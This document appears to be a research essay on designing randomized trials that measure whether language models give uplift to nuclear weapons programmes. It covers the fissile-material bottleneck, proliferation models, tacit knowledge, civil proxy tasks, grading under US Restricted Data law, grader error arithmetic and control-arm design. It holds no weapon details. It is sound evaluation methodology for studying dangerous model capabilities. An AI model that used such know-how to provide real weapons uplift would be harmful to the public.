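The Frontier Model Forum argued in January 2026 that a malicious actor's "principal bottleneck" is access to high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. It suggested that testing and strengthening the security of materials and facilities may be a better priority than testing AI models. Facilities protect the most sensitive material with several independent layers of physical and digital security, so that no single failure lets a thief in.

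Lackner and Kara, writing for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation in December 2025, think that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that such a group could possibly build a crude device from information that is already public. If so, the group's remaining obstacle is getting fissile material, and a model that explains public information does not remove it. They conclude that reducing the risk will fall disproportionately on the people who protect nuclear facilities, partly because anyone can disable the safeguards on a model whose files are freely available.

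The two reports should not count as independent findings, because both came out of the same workshops, which the Forum funded. The Forum represents AI developers, who have an interest in hearing that the main work lies elsewhere. The conclusion may still be right, and others have reached a similar one without the Forum's money. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) also call acquiring material the most significant technological barrier in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

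The practical advice is less convincing than the diagnosis. The Frontier Model Forum says researchers can avoid needing classified information about weapons by concentrating on the security of facilities and materials. Yet it also says that much of the critical information about security procedures and weaknesses is sensitive or classified, so studying facilities instead of weapons would still involve secret information. A realistic trial would also ask members of the public to plan thefts from real sites, which is hard to defend. Facility operators and regulators can test their own defences, and they already have secrecy rules for doing so.

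The workshops also considered sabotage of a nuclear facility, which could release a great deal of radiation without anyone building a weapon. A trial of weapons knowledge would not measure that danger.

### What a bottleneck does to the arithmetic

An example with invented probabilities shows how much the bottleneck matters. Suppose a group attempting to build a weapon has a 0.001 chance of obtaining the material. If it does, its chance of completing a working device is 0.1 without a language model and 0.2 with one. The total chance of success is the product of the two stages:

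- Without the model: 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.
- With the model: 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000.

The risk ratio is 2, and the absolute difference is 1 in 10,000.

A trial can only study the second stage, because it has to assume that participants already have the material. If it worked perfectly, it would find that the model raised success from 10% to 20%. The risk ratio of 2 would also be correct for the whole attempt, provided the model did not affect the first stage. But the absolute difference of 10 percentage points would be a thousand times too large for the whole attempt, because only one group in a thousand obtains the material. Reports of such a trial should therefore state that the absolute difference is conditional on having the material.

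A small absolute difference in the chance of success can still matter. Mackenzie and Spinardi estimate that the Hiroshima bomb killed 80,000 people immediately. If one success killed that many people, an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of success would add eight expected deaths per attempt. Whether that justifies restricting a model depends on how many groups would try, which no uplift trial can measure.

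The calculation also assumes that groups with material are as short of expertise as everybody else, which seems unlikely. A group that can obtain material is probably well funded and well organised, and may already have hired specialists. Suppose that 1,000 groups out of a million obtain the material, and 950 of them already have the expertise. Those 950 have a 0.2 chance of success with or without a model. The model helps only the other 50, raising their chance from 0.1 to 0.2.

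| | Groups with material | Successes without a model | Successes with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already have the expertise | 950 | 190 | 190 |
| Lack the expertise | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 195 | 200 |

The model now adds 5 successes per million attempts instead of 100, and the risk ratio falls from 2 to about 1.03. A trial of novices could still correctly find that the model doubled their chance of success, but novices almost never reach the stage where that would matter. A trial needs participants who resemble the people who can get fissile material, because the benefit to those people is what counts.

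The assumption could also fail in the opposite direction. Several of the 32 experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues feared that AI, together with advanced manufacturing, could make it easier to produce weapons-usable material in secret. If a model doubled the chance at both stages in the original example, the overall chance would rise from 1 to 4 in 10,000. The experts' concerns are not measurements, and the interviewees also stressed how difficult it is to create and maintain a weapons programme. Still, the concerns are a reason not to treat the first probability as fixed, and the bottleneck argument is weaker if AI makes material easier to obtain.

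### Could AI replace scarce experts?

A state with its own nuclear industry, however, may be able to make fissile material rather than steal it. If its chance of success at the first stage were 0.5, the same improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 at the second stage would raise its overall chance from 5% to 10%. The model would add 5 percentage points instead of 0.01.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) makes the main case for taking this possibility seriously. It argues that language models may soon supply expertise that a weapons programme would otherwise need from skilled staff. Developers have no commercial reason to build a model for weapons work, but they have strong reasons to make general models good at mathematics, programming and science. A state could then get much of the benefit from a product made for other customers. Governments put off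 by the complexity of a weapons programme might begin to think it feasible.

To explore what would follow, they built a mathematical model of a race between hiding a programme and detecting one. Each side has an index of its capability, and their difference, which they call the Relative Advantage Index, is

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t),

where P is the ability to evade detection, D is the ability to detect, and t is time in years. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the detectors begin well ahead. P then grows along an S-shaped curve to a ceiling of 120, while D improves in occasional jumps. The chance of detecting a secret programme falls as P overtakes D, but never below 10%.

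In the basic version, secret attempts begin at an average rate of 0.05 a year. Once concealment is clearly ahead, 90% of them escape detection, so each further year adds about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected attempts. The result therefore depends mostly on when P overtakes D. If the technologies that help a proliferator progress slowly, this happens after about six years, and the expected ten-year total is 0.17 undetected attempts, with a 16% chance of at least one. With the fastest progress, it happens after about one year, and the expected total is 0.40, with a 33% chance of at least one.

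These figures are not evidence that AI helps anybody build a weapon. Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic, not a prediction, and they chose the growth rates in advance. Because some AI capabilities have doubled every seven months, their fastest case assumes that the technologies helping proliferators do the same. P also combines AI with other technologies, such as 3D printing, and it represents the ability to hide a programme, which a trial of scientific skill would not measure. An undetected attempt might still not produce a weapon.

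The model does show why holding the number of attempts constant can be misleading. In another version, more states start secret programmes once they think they are unlikely to be caught, and the attempt rate can rise up to fourfold. The fastest case then gives a 76% chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years. The size of that effect is also assumed, but the mechanism is reasonable, and a trial cannot detect it because its participants have already agreed to take part.

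The case for substitution has a weakness similar to the one in the table of groups with material. To justify their attempt rate, Allison and Herzog point to about ten advanced countries that have complete knowledge of the nuclear fuel cycle but no weapons. Those countries already have many scientists and engineers, so they need a substitute less. A model might still help them, because knowing how to make material is different from knowing how to make a weapon. It could make more difference to a country with few specialists, but such a country would find it harder to produce the material. Allison and Herzog accept that limits on material would constrain even a programme with extremely capable AI.

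Allison and Herzog also cite a contrary view from Montgomery (2025), who suggests that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as some did with earlier equipment. They reply that general-purpose AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who can use it. Even so, a badly run programme might still make poor use of those people's work.

### What written instructions leave out

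Whether a model can replace an expert depends partly on how much of the expert's knowledge has been put into words. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, MacKenzie and Spinardi define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If the knowledge simply hasn't been written down, a model might work it out from related material or help a user discover it, but a written answer will not be enough if it can only be learned through practice.

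MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the wartime history of Los Alamos, the spread of weapons to other countries, and interviews with nearly 50 current or former members of weapons laboratories. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, which reprints their study, recounts that the first physicists on the project understood the basic science fairly well but greatly underestimated the engineering. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought the theoretical problems might need three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones. Within three years of the laboratory's early plans, it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

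Later programmes had trouble even with good information. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American bomb from a spy, yet took about four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. This is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than it appears, because the Soviet Union also had to build the industry that produced the fissile material. Livermore's early history is a better comparison. Dennis notes that its designers had access to all the written knowledge at Los Alamos and worked in the same country, but their first two tests failed. However, the designers had chosen to try unfamiliar ideas, so inexperience was not the only difference between the two laboratories.

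MacKenzie cautions against pushing the argument too far. Later programmes know from earlier ones roughly how hard the task is, and they can borrow skills from civil nuclear power and other military work. He and Spinardi also could not rule out simpler routes to a crude weapon. What counts as tacit knowledge also changes. Dennis gives the example of a common method for copying DNA, which once depended on a technician with exceptional manual skill and now mostly depends on a machine that laboratories can buy.

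Dennis concludes that programmes without this kind of knowledge will probably not stop, but will fail more often early on, spend more and take longer. He reports that an American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer. If a model reduces the need for experience, trial participants should leave fewer mistakes undetected and lose less time to them, so a trial that records only whether participants finish could miss the effect.

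### Four outcomes a trial could use

Researchers can look for such effects without asking anybody to work on a weapon. The main candidate outcomes are written knowledge, error detection, performance on civil proxy tasks, and time saved by trained staff. A proxy task is a harmless or unclassified task used in place of one researchers cannot test. Validity here means how closely an outcome reflects the ability people are worried about.

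| Outcome | Validity | Safety | Measurability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge | Low: people may repeat facts they can't use | High if the questions are civil; poor if they concern weapons | High: answers can be fixed in advance |
| Error detection | Moderate: judgement matters in any technical programme | High if the documents are civil | High: researchers know which errors they planted |
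| Civil proxy task, such as radiation shielding | Uncertain: depends on whether the benefit transfers | High | High: established methods give the answer |
| Time saved by trained staff | Moderate to high for state programmes; low for novices | High if the task is civil | High if the required standard is fixed |

Written knowledge is the easiest outcome to test but the least informative. Trained participants may already know the answers, and a file of weapons questions with correct answers would be worth stealing. Knowledge of civil nuclear science is a useful secondary outcome. If the model does not improve participants' scores even on that, there is little reason to expect it to help with harder work.

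In an error-detection task, participants look for mistakes that researchers have put in a technical document. This comes closer to testing the judgement that weapons designers said their codes could not replace. It also tests a weakness of language models, which can confidently give wrong answers. The document should come from civil work, because a corrected version of a flawed weapons document would be dangerous even if every participant did badly.

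Scoring should count false alarms as well as errors found, because a participant who calls every step wrong will find every mistake. Suppose a document has 50 steps, 10 of which contain errors. Participants without a model find 5 errors on average and wrongly reject 1 correct step, while those with a model find 8 but wrongly reject 4. The model has helped them find more errors but also made them waste more time on sound work. Researchers would have to decide beforehand how many false alarms an extra error found is worth. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so researchers would do better to collect real mistakes from the civilian work of students or engineers.

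Radiation shielding is a good example of a civil proxy. Participants could work out how much shielding a hospital X-ray room needs to keep the dose in the next room below the legal limit. The task requires physics, careful calculation and sensible assumptions, and engineers can check the answer reliably. Grading would be much easier because it would not require secret information.

The weakness of a hospital shielding task is that a model may have read a great deal about shielding and very little about the work the task is meant to represent. The proxy will exaggerate the model's value for a secret subject if the model helps by recalling published examples, but more of the benefit should transfer if it helps through general skill in physics and calculation, which Allison and Herzog emphasise. Researchers could partly test this with several civil tasks, some with many published examples and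 some with few. If the benefit shrank sharply on the obscure tasks, that would be a reason not to apply the result to weapons. A steady benefit would support the proxy but not prove that the benefit extends to classified work.

Time saved by trained staff is the outcome that best fits the argument about state programmes. Researchers would give nuclear engineers a demanding civil problem and compare how long each arm took to reach a fixed standard. This comparison is still informative when nearly everyone eventually succeeds, whereas a pass-or-fail trial would show a ceiling effect. The standard has to include accuracy, or a model could appear helpful by getting people to finish bad work sooner. The analysis should also include people who run out of time, recorded as unfinished, because dropping them would remove the slowest participants.

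The same design could test whether a model can substitute for experts. Researchers could measure whether two engineers with a model do as well as four without one, instead of comparing teams of equal size. Allison and Herzog are concerned that a programme will need fewer experts, so this would test their claim more closely than comparing test scores. It would also show whether the model replaces a colleague's knowledge but not the colleague's habit of noticing when something is wrong.

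Time savings need the same caution as success rates, because expertise is only part of a programme. Suppose a programme spends eight years producing material and then two years on expert work. A model that halves the time for expert work saves one year, or 10% of the total. If the experts work while others produce the material, the model may save nothing, because the material still takes eight years. A trial result of "50% faster" would therefore greatly overstate the time saved on the whole programme, even though it is accurate for the task.

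For a trial about state programmes, time to an accurate result on civil tasks seems the best primary endpoint, with error detection as the main secondary one. For novices, error detection is probably the better primary endpoint, because many would never reach the required standard and timing them would reveal little. To estimate the probability that somebody will build a weapon, analysts would also need evidence on access to material and on how many groups or governments would try.

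## Grading answers when the correct ones are classified

Answers about nuclear weapons are much harder to grade than answers about civil tasks, such as shielding an X-ray room, because the law restricts what experts with access to classified information may say about an answer, even if the person who wrote it never saw any. This limits who can grade a trial and what the researchers can publish. Grading errors can also make the uplift look smaller or larger than it is.

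### What counts as Restricted Data

American law defines Restricted Data broadly. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, it is "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition does not depend on who produced the data, so lawyers often call such information "born secret".

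Read literally, the definition would cover much of a university course on reactors. The Department of Energy narrows it by regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) lists areas that officials generally presume to be unclassified, including basic physics, engineering and civilian power reactors, but not uranium enrichment technology. It also lists areas they generally presume to be classified, including detailed weapon designs.

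New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the department's Director of Classification rules on it. The Director's considerations include whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help terrorists or hostile states, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. The Director cannot classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

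People with no government contract can produce Restricted Data too. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify such private information, and must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not give any details. Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy, traces these limits to a 1998 regulation issued in response to public interest groups' criticism of classifying private work at all.

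The Department of Energy used the power in 2001 to classify parts of SILEX, a privately developed uranium enrichment process, and announced this in its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001). The owners did not contest the decision. Secrecy News at first called the case unique but later published a correction. One official recalled a similar decision about another enrichment technology, and a former official recalled that in the early 1970s the government had considered some of a private company's fusion work classified.

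Those cases concerned valuable new technology, and it is unclear how the rules would apply to an essay that a paid volunteer has just written with a chatbot. New information that fits the definition is presumed secret from the start, yet if it was privately generated, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must decide whether to classify it. The courts have not settled how far the government can restrict people who never had access to secrets. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

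An answer can be classified even if it draws only on open sources. The Nth Country physicists used only open sources, and government reviewers still blacked out most of their design. A cautious team would therefore treat participants' answers as potentially classified until officials have reviewed them.

The regulations may change. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule that would have made them expire after five years unless the department extended them. It withdrew the rule in July after objections, but a companion proposal could still lead to the same result, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). The definition would still apply if the regulations expired, because it is in a statute.

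### Why cleared experts may not confirm or deny

People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy or classification status of published information that is, or might be, Restricted Data. This rule still applies after a leak, because unauthorised publication does not automatically declassify information.

Suppose public sources make five incompatible claims about a secret fact, and one of them is right. Someone who reads all five still doesn't know which to believe. An expert who confirms the right one, or rules out the other four, has disclosed the secret.

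The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would let an unauthorised person locate classified information or confirm its secrecy or accuracy. Training slides from EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors, widen the definition slightly to any activity that "could potentially" have these effects. Marking a passage in a public document as accurate counts as a comment. Refusing to answer can also be revealing, because an expert who discusses nine claims and says "no comment" to the tenth draws attention to the tenth. The department therefore advises staff to decline whole types of question.

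A mark is a judgement about accuracy, so a cleared expert who gave individual marks to an uncleared researcher would probably break the rule, unless the expert knew that the specific information was unclassified.

Penalties for disclosure range from administrative sanctions to prosecution. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who discloses Restricted Data, however they obtained it, with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation faces up to ten years in prison. *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, also in the U.S. Code, makes it a separate offence for current and former government employees and contractors to knowingly pass such data to an unauthorised person, whether or not they expect harm. A retired weapons designer therefore cannot mark answers as freely as an ordinary member of the public could.

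Other nuclear states have different rules. French criminal law on defence secrets protects information that the authorities have formally classified, so it does not presume that a private person's new work is secret. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly binds people who receive information through government work, but ministers can also forbid anyone to disclose information about uranium enrichment technology. Moving a trial abroad would not necessarily avoid American law, which would still bind cleared American graders. A team with graders in two countries would have to satisfy both legal systems.

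### How marks can give away answers

Researchers running biology trials could give graders a written rubric and, in principle, publish it, but a public rubric for weapons questions cannot contain secret answers. Even a rubric made entirely of public facts may be a problem, because American officials can classify a combination of unclassified facts if together they reveal something secret. They can also classify a large collection of such facts if its selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value, and a good rubric has to be well selected, well arranged and complete.

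Scores can reveal the correct answers even if the rubric stays secret. Suppose two participants each make ten claims and their answers differ in only one. If one scores 7 and the other scores 6, anyone who has both answers and both scores can tell which version of that claim the graders accept. The same reasoning works with more participants and more differences, though it takes more arithmetic.

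Averages for a whole arm are much safer, but not always harmless. If everyone in one arm relied on the same public claim and nobody passed, a published pass rate of 0% would cast doubt on that claim. Publishing results for two versions of a test that differ by one question would reveal how participants did on that question.

Researchers need to decide what they will release before anyone marks an answer, and follow that decision whatever the results are. Withholding only the awkward results would be as revealing as a selective "no comment". A reasonable rule would be to release the number of passes in each arm and nothing about individuals. Participants would not learn their own marks either, because they know what they wrote and could infer whether it was correct.

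Under that rule, readers can see whether the model helped, but not which part of the work it helped with or whether the graders made sensible decisions.

### Four ways to mark the work

| Arrangement | Main source of error | Who could audit the marks | What it may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared graders who release only totals | Oversights, and blind spots that the graders share | Other cleared experts | Totals for each arm, after official review |
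| Uncleared experts using open literature | Published mistakes count as correct | Other uncleared experts | Totals and agreement rates; releasing the rubric is risky |
| Proxy tasks with public answers | Marking is accurate, but the benefit may not transfer to weapons work | Anyone qualified | Answers, rubric and anonymous individual marks |
| Automated marking | The same mistake repeated across many answers | Anyone who can inspect and run the marker | As much as the secrecy of its answer key allows |

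Only cleared graders can compare an answer with the classified correct one, and they can still be wrong. Experts trained in the same programme may reject an unfamiliar approach that would work, or overlook the same mistake. A second panel from another laboratory could catch some of these errors, but outsiders would have to trust both panels. They could check only the parts of the trial that contain no secrets, such as random assignment and the arithmetic on the totals.

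As a partial remedy, the researchers could mix in some answers to difficult civil questions that outside experts have already marked, then publish how often the cleared graders agreed with those experts. This would expose careless marking, although the graders might be better or worse at marking weapons questions. The trial's rubric and individual marks could go into a classified addendum. The Code of Federal Regulations recommends this arrangement for making as much of a document public as possible.

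A developer would need a government partner for all this. Anthropic acknowledged that nuclear risks are hard for a private company to evaluate alone (Salem, 2025, *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*). The NNSA's list of warning signs would not be enough, because a grader could not use it to determine whether an answer is right.

Uncleared experts are easier to recruit, and nobody could mistake their marks for official confirmation. However, those marks measure agreement with the open literature. A model trained on public sources will probably repeat a mistake that is common in them, the participant may copy it, and a grader who consults the same sources may mark it correct. Participants in the control arm can make the same mistake, but they will read fewer sources and so repeat it less often. The trial will therefore probably exaggerate the uplift. The panel's rubric would also be an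 organised guide to what experts believe about weapons, so the researchers would have good reason to keep it private even if no official had classified it.

With proxy tasks, anybody can check the marks, and the researchers can publish the questions and the reasons for each grading decision after the trial. Choosing topics from areas presumed unclassified, such as engineering and civilian reactors, would avoid most legal difficulties. But better marking would not show whether a benefit on civil work extends to weapons work.

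Automated marking can use either a program that checks fixed answers or a language model. The program is fast and consistent, but it can't grade an open-ended plan. A language model can, but it may reward confident prose, miss the same technical mistake every time, or favour text that resembles its own. Running the model twice is a weaker check than asking a second expert, because both runs may share the same fault.

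Automated marking still needs an answer key. If the key is classified, the program must run on a classified system, and only cleared people can audit it. The researchers also could not let outsiders submit answers to the marker, because someone could work out the key by changing one claim at a time and watching the score. Anyone could rerun the marking with a public key, so automated marking works well with proxy tasks.

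For a team outside government, proxy tasks with public answers seem the best choice. A program can grade some of the answers, and human experts can grade the rest. Graders with security clearances are worth paying for when a government needs to know whether results on civil tasks hold for weapons questions. Having uncleared graders mark weapons questions is the least attractive option, because it creates a hazardous rubric without establishing which answers are true.

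### How marking errors shrink the uplift

Even graders who know the correct answers make mistakes, and their mistakes change the measured uplift. Suppose that the true success rate is 5% in the control arm and 10% in the treatment arm, so the true risk ratio is 2. The graders recognise 90% of successes and wrongly pass 5% of failures. The observed pass rate in each arm is the share of genuine successes they recognise plus the share of failures they wrongly pass:

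- Control arm: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925, or 9.25%.
- Treatment arm: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135, or 13.5%.

The risk ratio falls to 13.5 ÷ 9.25, or about 1.46. The absolute difference falls less, from 5 percentage points to 4.25.

Almost all of the drop in the risk ratio comes from graders passing failures. If they missed 10% of successes but never passed a failure, the observed rates would be 4.5% and 9%, and the ratio would still be 2. Failures are so common in this example that passing 5% of them produces slightly more than half of all passes in the control arm. Raising the graders' recognition of successes from 90% to 100% would increase the ratio only to 1.49, whereas cutting wrong passes from 5% to 1% of failures would increase it to 1.82.

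Scarce expert time is therefore best spent checking passes. If a second grader with the same error rates rereads every pass, and an answer counts as a success only if both graders accept it, the observed rates become about 4.3% and 8.3%, and their ratio recovers to 1.94. In a trial with 100 people in each arm, this would take about 23 extra readings. OpenAI's rule for o1, rechecking only the highest risk ratings, suits this purpose better because the aim is to compare two arms fairly. Rereading some randomly chosen failures would still help estimate how many successes the graders missed.

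The calculation assumes that the two graders make mistakes independently. If the same misleading answers fool both, the second reading helps much less, and in the worst case the ratio stays at 1.46.

### When fluent mistakes inflate the uplift

The analysis so far assumes that graders are equally fallible in both arms. That may not be realistic, because language models write fluently and use the right technical vocabulary even when they are wrong. Graders often treat clear organisation and confident terminology as signs that a writer understands the subject. These signs are useful in ordinary student work but much less reliable when a model wrote the text. A tired grader is also more likely to miss a mistake in a long answer.

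Suppose that the model has no effect, so the true success rate is 5% in both arms, but the graders wrongly pass 5% of failures in the control arm and 10% in the treatment arm. The control arm's observed rate is still 9.25%, but the treatment arm's is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14%. The observed risk ratio is about 1.51, although the true ratio is 1.

If the model really doubles the success rate, the same unequal errors give an observed ratio of about 1.95, which is close to the true ratio of 2 only because two biases happen to nearly cancel. If graders wrongly passed 15% of failures in the treatment arm, the observed ratio would rise to about 2.43.

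Graders could also be biased against model-written answers. A grader who dislikes model-written prose may look harder for faults in it, or mark it down for sounding like a chatbot. Nobody can tell in advance which bias will be stronger, so researchers need to test their graders on both kinds of writing. They could mix answers with known mistakes, some written by people and some by models, in with the participants' answers. If the subject is classified, a separate panel with security clearances would have to agree on which test answers were wrong.

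### Blinding, double marking and agreement

Blinding helps prevent graders from favouring one arm, deliberately or unconsciously. Researchers can put every answer into the same typeface and layout, remove any mention of a chatbot, and mix the arms in random order. They should not rewrite the answers to hide the model's style, because rewriting could repair a mistake or add one. They can check the blinding by asking graders to guess which arm each answer came from. If graders guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding has partly failed, and the test answers become more important. Even perfect blinding would not stop a grader from overlooking a mistake in a fluent answer.

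Secrecy slightly complicates unblinding, because somebody has to match the marks to the trial arms and the individual marks cannot leave the secure facility. The researchers could send in the list of assignments after the graders had finalised their marks. A cleared statistician could then calculate the totals for each arm, and only those totals would leave the facility.

Double marking, in which two people mark the same answer independently, shows how consistent the graders are. Gupta and colleagues used it for the nuclear plans in their study. Graders should record their marks before discussing them, as RAND's experts did, because discussion can produce agreement without making anyone more accurate.

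Simple percentage agreement is misleading when most answers fail. Two graders who failed everything would agree 100% of the time and learn nothing. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between graders, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the treatment arm of the original example, two independent graders would agree on about 90% of answers. Because they would agree on about 77% by chance, kappa would be about 0.56. In the control arm, equally skilled graders would also agree on about 90%, but kappa would be only 0.41 because successes are rarer. A low kappa in a trial with few successes therefore doesn't prove that the graders are poor, and researchers should also publish the raw agreement.

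Graders who agree closely can still be wrong, since those with the same sources or training may make the same mistakes. Measuring their error rates requires giving them answers whose quality is already known.

If researchers know those rates, they can correct the result. To estimate the true success rate, they subtract the false-pass rate from the observed success rate, then divide by the difference between the recognition rate and the false-pass rate. For the treatment arm in the original example, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10, which matches the true success rate of 10%. If the graders treat the two arms differently, each arm needs its own error rates.

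The correction is sensitive to small mistakes in those rates. Assuming a false-pass rate of 4% instead of 5% would give a risk ratio of about 1.81, and assuming 6% would give 2.31. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point would require roughly 1,800 answers known to be wrong, far more than any cleared panel is likely to mark. Researchers running a small trial should therefore report the risk ratio under several plausible false-pass rates, including some that are higher for the treatment arm. If the uplift disappears under a rate that the test answers cannot rule out, they do not yet have good evidence that the model helped.

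## Choosing participants, comparison group and sample size

Marking errors matter most in a small trial, and a nuclear trial will probably be small because the most relevant people are hard to recruit. The number of participants it needs depends on who they are, what the control arm may use and how large an effect must be to matter.

### Novices or experts

Most biology trials tested novices, for good practical reasons. Untrained people vastly outnumber specialists, and if training doesn't affect who wants to cause mass deaths, they outnumber specialists among would-be attackers by the same ratio. Novices are also easier to recruit, although Gupta and colleagues still had to invite more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants across four subjects. And a simple rule, such as a limit on laboratory experience, produces a fairly uniform group of novices, whereas two experts may differ by 20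 years of practice.

Gupta and colleagues give two further reasons for excluding skilled people. The first is that such people can already plan an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect. This is wrong for a trial with a proper control arm, because existing skill raises scores in both arms and is more likely to hide an effect than to exaggerate one. The second is that the criterion in most developers' safety policies is whether a model enables people who previously posed no credible threat. That is a fair reading of the policies, but the criterion itself may be wrong.

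Critics of novice trials think these trials can miss the help that models give experts. They argue that experts will benefit from a model earlier than novices because they can phrase precise questions and spot bad answers. By the time a trial finds that novices can do dangerous work, experts may have had the same help for years. Past attackers were not always novices either. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that experts can use AI agents to try out far more designs than before, so a model may extend what the most capable people can do as well as help beginners catch up.

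The evidence on whether novices or experts gain more from AI is thin. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that RAND ran for AISI with 157 people of different skill levels. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically trained participants. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant, and the trained group may have had less room to improve. Almost nobody in either arm succeeded at the harder attacks, so the trial has little bearing on the critics' claim, which is about difficult work. In OpenAI's 2024 biology trial, experts appeared to gain more than students, but the experts used a less restricted model.

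Novices' greater numbers matter much less in the nuclear case, because a lone novice has almost no chance of getting fissile material. A state team is the most worrying user, since a state may be able to produce the material itself, but no researcher can recruit one. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* and found that this is a general problem in security research. Researchers use students or professionals as stand-ins for attackers, whose motives and incentives differ. Even legitimate experts can cost too much to recruit. One interviewee who wanted to study lawyers settled for law students.

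The best available stand-ins are probably early-career physicists and engineers who have never worked on weapons. They resemble the staff a small programme might hire, and they know enough to act on good advice. Recruiting people from neighbouring fields would be more informative than recruiting nuclear specialists, who might do so well on civil tasks that the model could add little. A trial with novices could still be worth running as a separate study of a different threat.

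Expert trials will be harder to run. Righetti, in his essay for METR, warns that expert teams are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define when the work is new, and that such studies need closer oversight. Civil tasks with known answers largely avoid the problem of defining success, but they leave out original research.

### A fair control arm

The control arm should have everything the treatment arm has except the model. In a nuclear trial with civil tasks, both arms should have the same open literature, hours and computing resources.

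Both arms can have the same library and database access, but researchers should not hand out the key source for a task. In one biology task, handing it out probably removed much of the model's benefit. Keeping hours equal requires some supervision, because participants may continue working at home. Hong and colleagues banned study outside the sessions and gave participants their assigned tools only during study hours.

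Researchers can easily overlook differences in the computing tools available to each arm. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed while planning a trial that some chatbots can run programs as well as write them. If the control arm has only a web browser, the trial will partly measure the benefit of being able to run programs. Both arms therefore need the same programming software, with AI assistants switched off for controls. Another interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion long before language models, so researchers also have to decide which tools count as AI and publish the list.

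Blocking the control group's access to chatbots and AI search summaries is standard practice, but researchers must still decide which other online resources to allow. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that Anthropic has described its control condition as "2023 level online resources", and that such a definition leaves researchers many choices. Websites increasingly contain text written by models, which no firewall will block. Limiting the control group to older pages would exclude most of this text, but also recent research.

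Controls who secretly use a model shrink the measured uplift. If 10% of the control arm does this and benefits as much as the treatment arm, the observed difference falls by 10%, and the trial needs about 23% more people (1 ÷ 0.9²) to detect it. If 20% cheat, it needs about 56% more. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two arms, and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. The main analysis should still include those who confess, because they may differ from other controls. Researchers can exclude them in a second analysis to see whether the result changes.

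Hong and colleagues barred participants from asking other people for help, and it seems better to do the same here in both arms and to state that the result applies to people working alone. A reasonable objection is that a real attacker could post on forums or email a professor. Researchers could allow such contact in both arms, and the model would still be the only planned difference. But a well-connected physicist might get more from one colleague than from any chatbot, which would make the results much noisier.

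The comparison group also depends on the decision the trial will inform. An internet-only arm measures what the model adds to a world without language models. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may also want to know what it adds to models that anyone can already download, which would require a third arm using the best of those models. This third arm should not replace the internet-only arm. Paskov and colleagues report one expert's worry about a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model looks only slightly better than the last while the total change becomes large.

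### Training and refusals

Participants who use a model badly will make it look weak. Researchers can measure participants' skill with models before the trial, teach everyone the basics, or do both. Hong and colleagues trained all their participants before assigning them to arms, using general examples unrelated to the study tasks. If only the treatment arm were trained, the trial could not separate the effect of the training from the effect of the model.

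*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stratifying by AI literacy, that is, randomizing separately among people with similar experience so that neither arm gets most of the skilled users. This makes the comparison fairer but does not make the participants better at using models. An expert quoted by Paskov and colleagues says people often confuse how much a model helps today's users with how much the same model would help after users had spent a few years learning to exploit it. A trial with ordinary training measures only the first. To get closer to measuring the second, researchers could give some of the treatment arm several weeks of practice using models on unrelated civil work.

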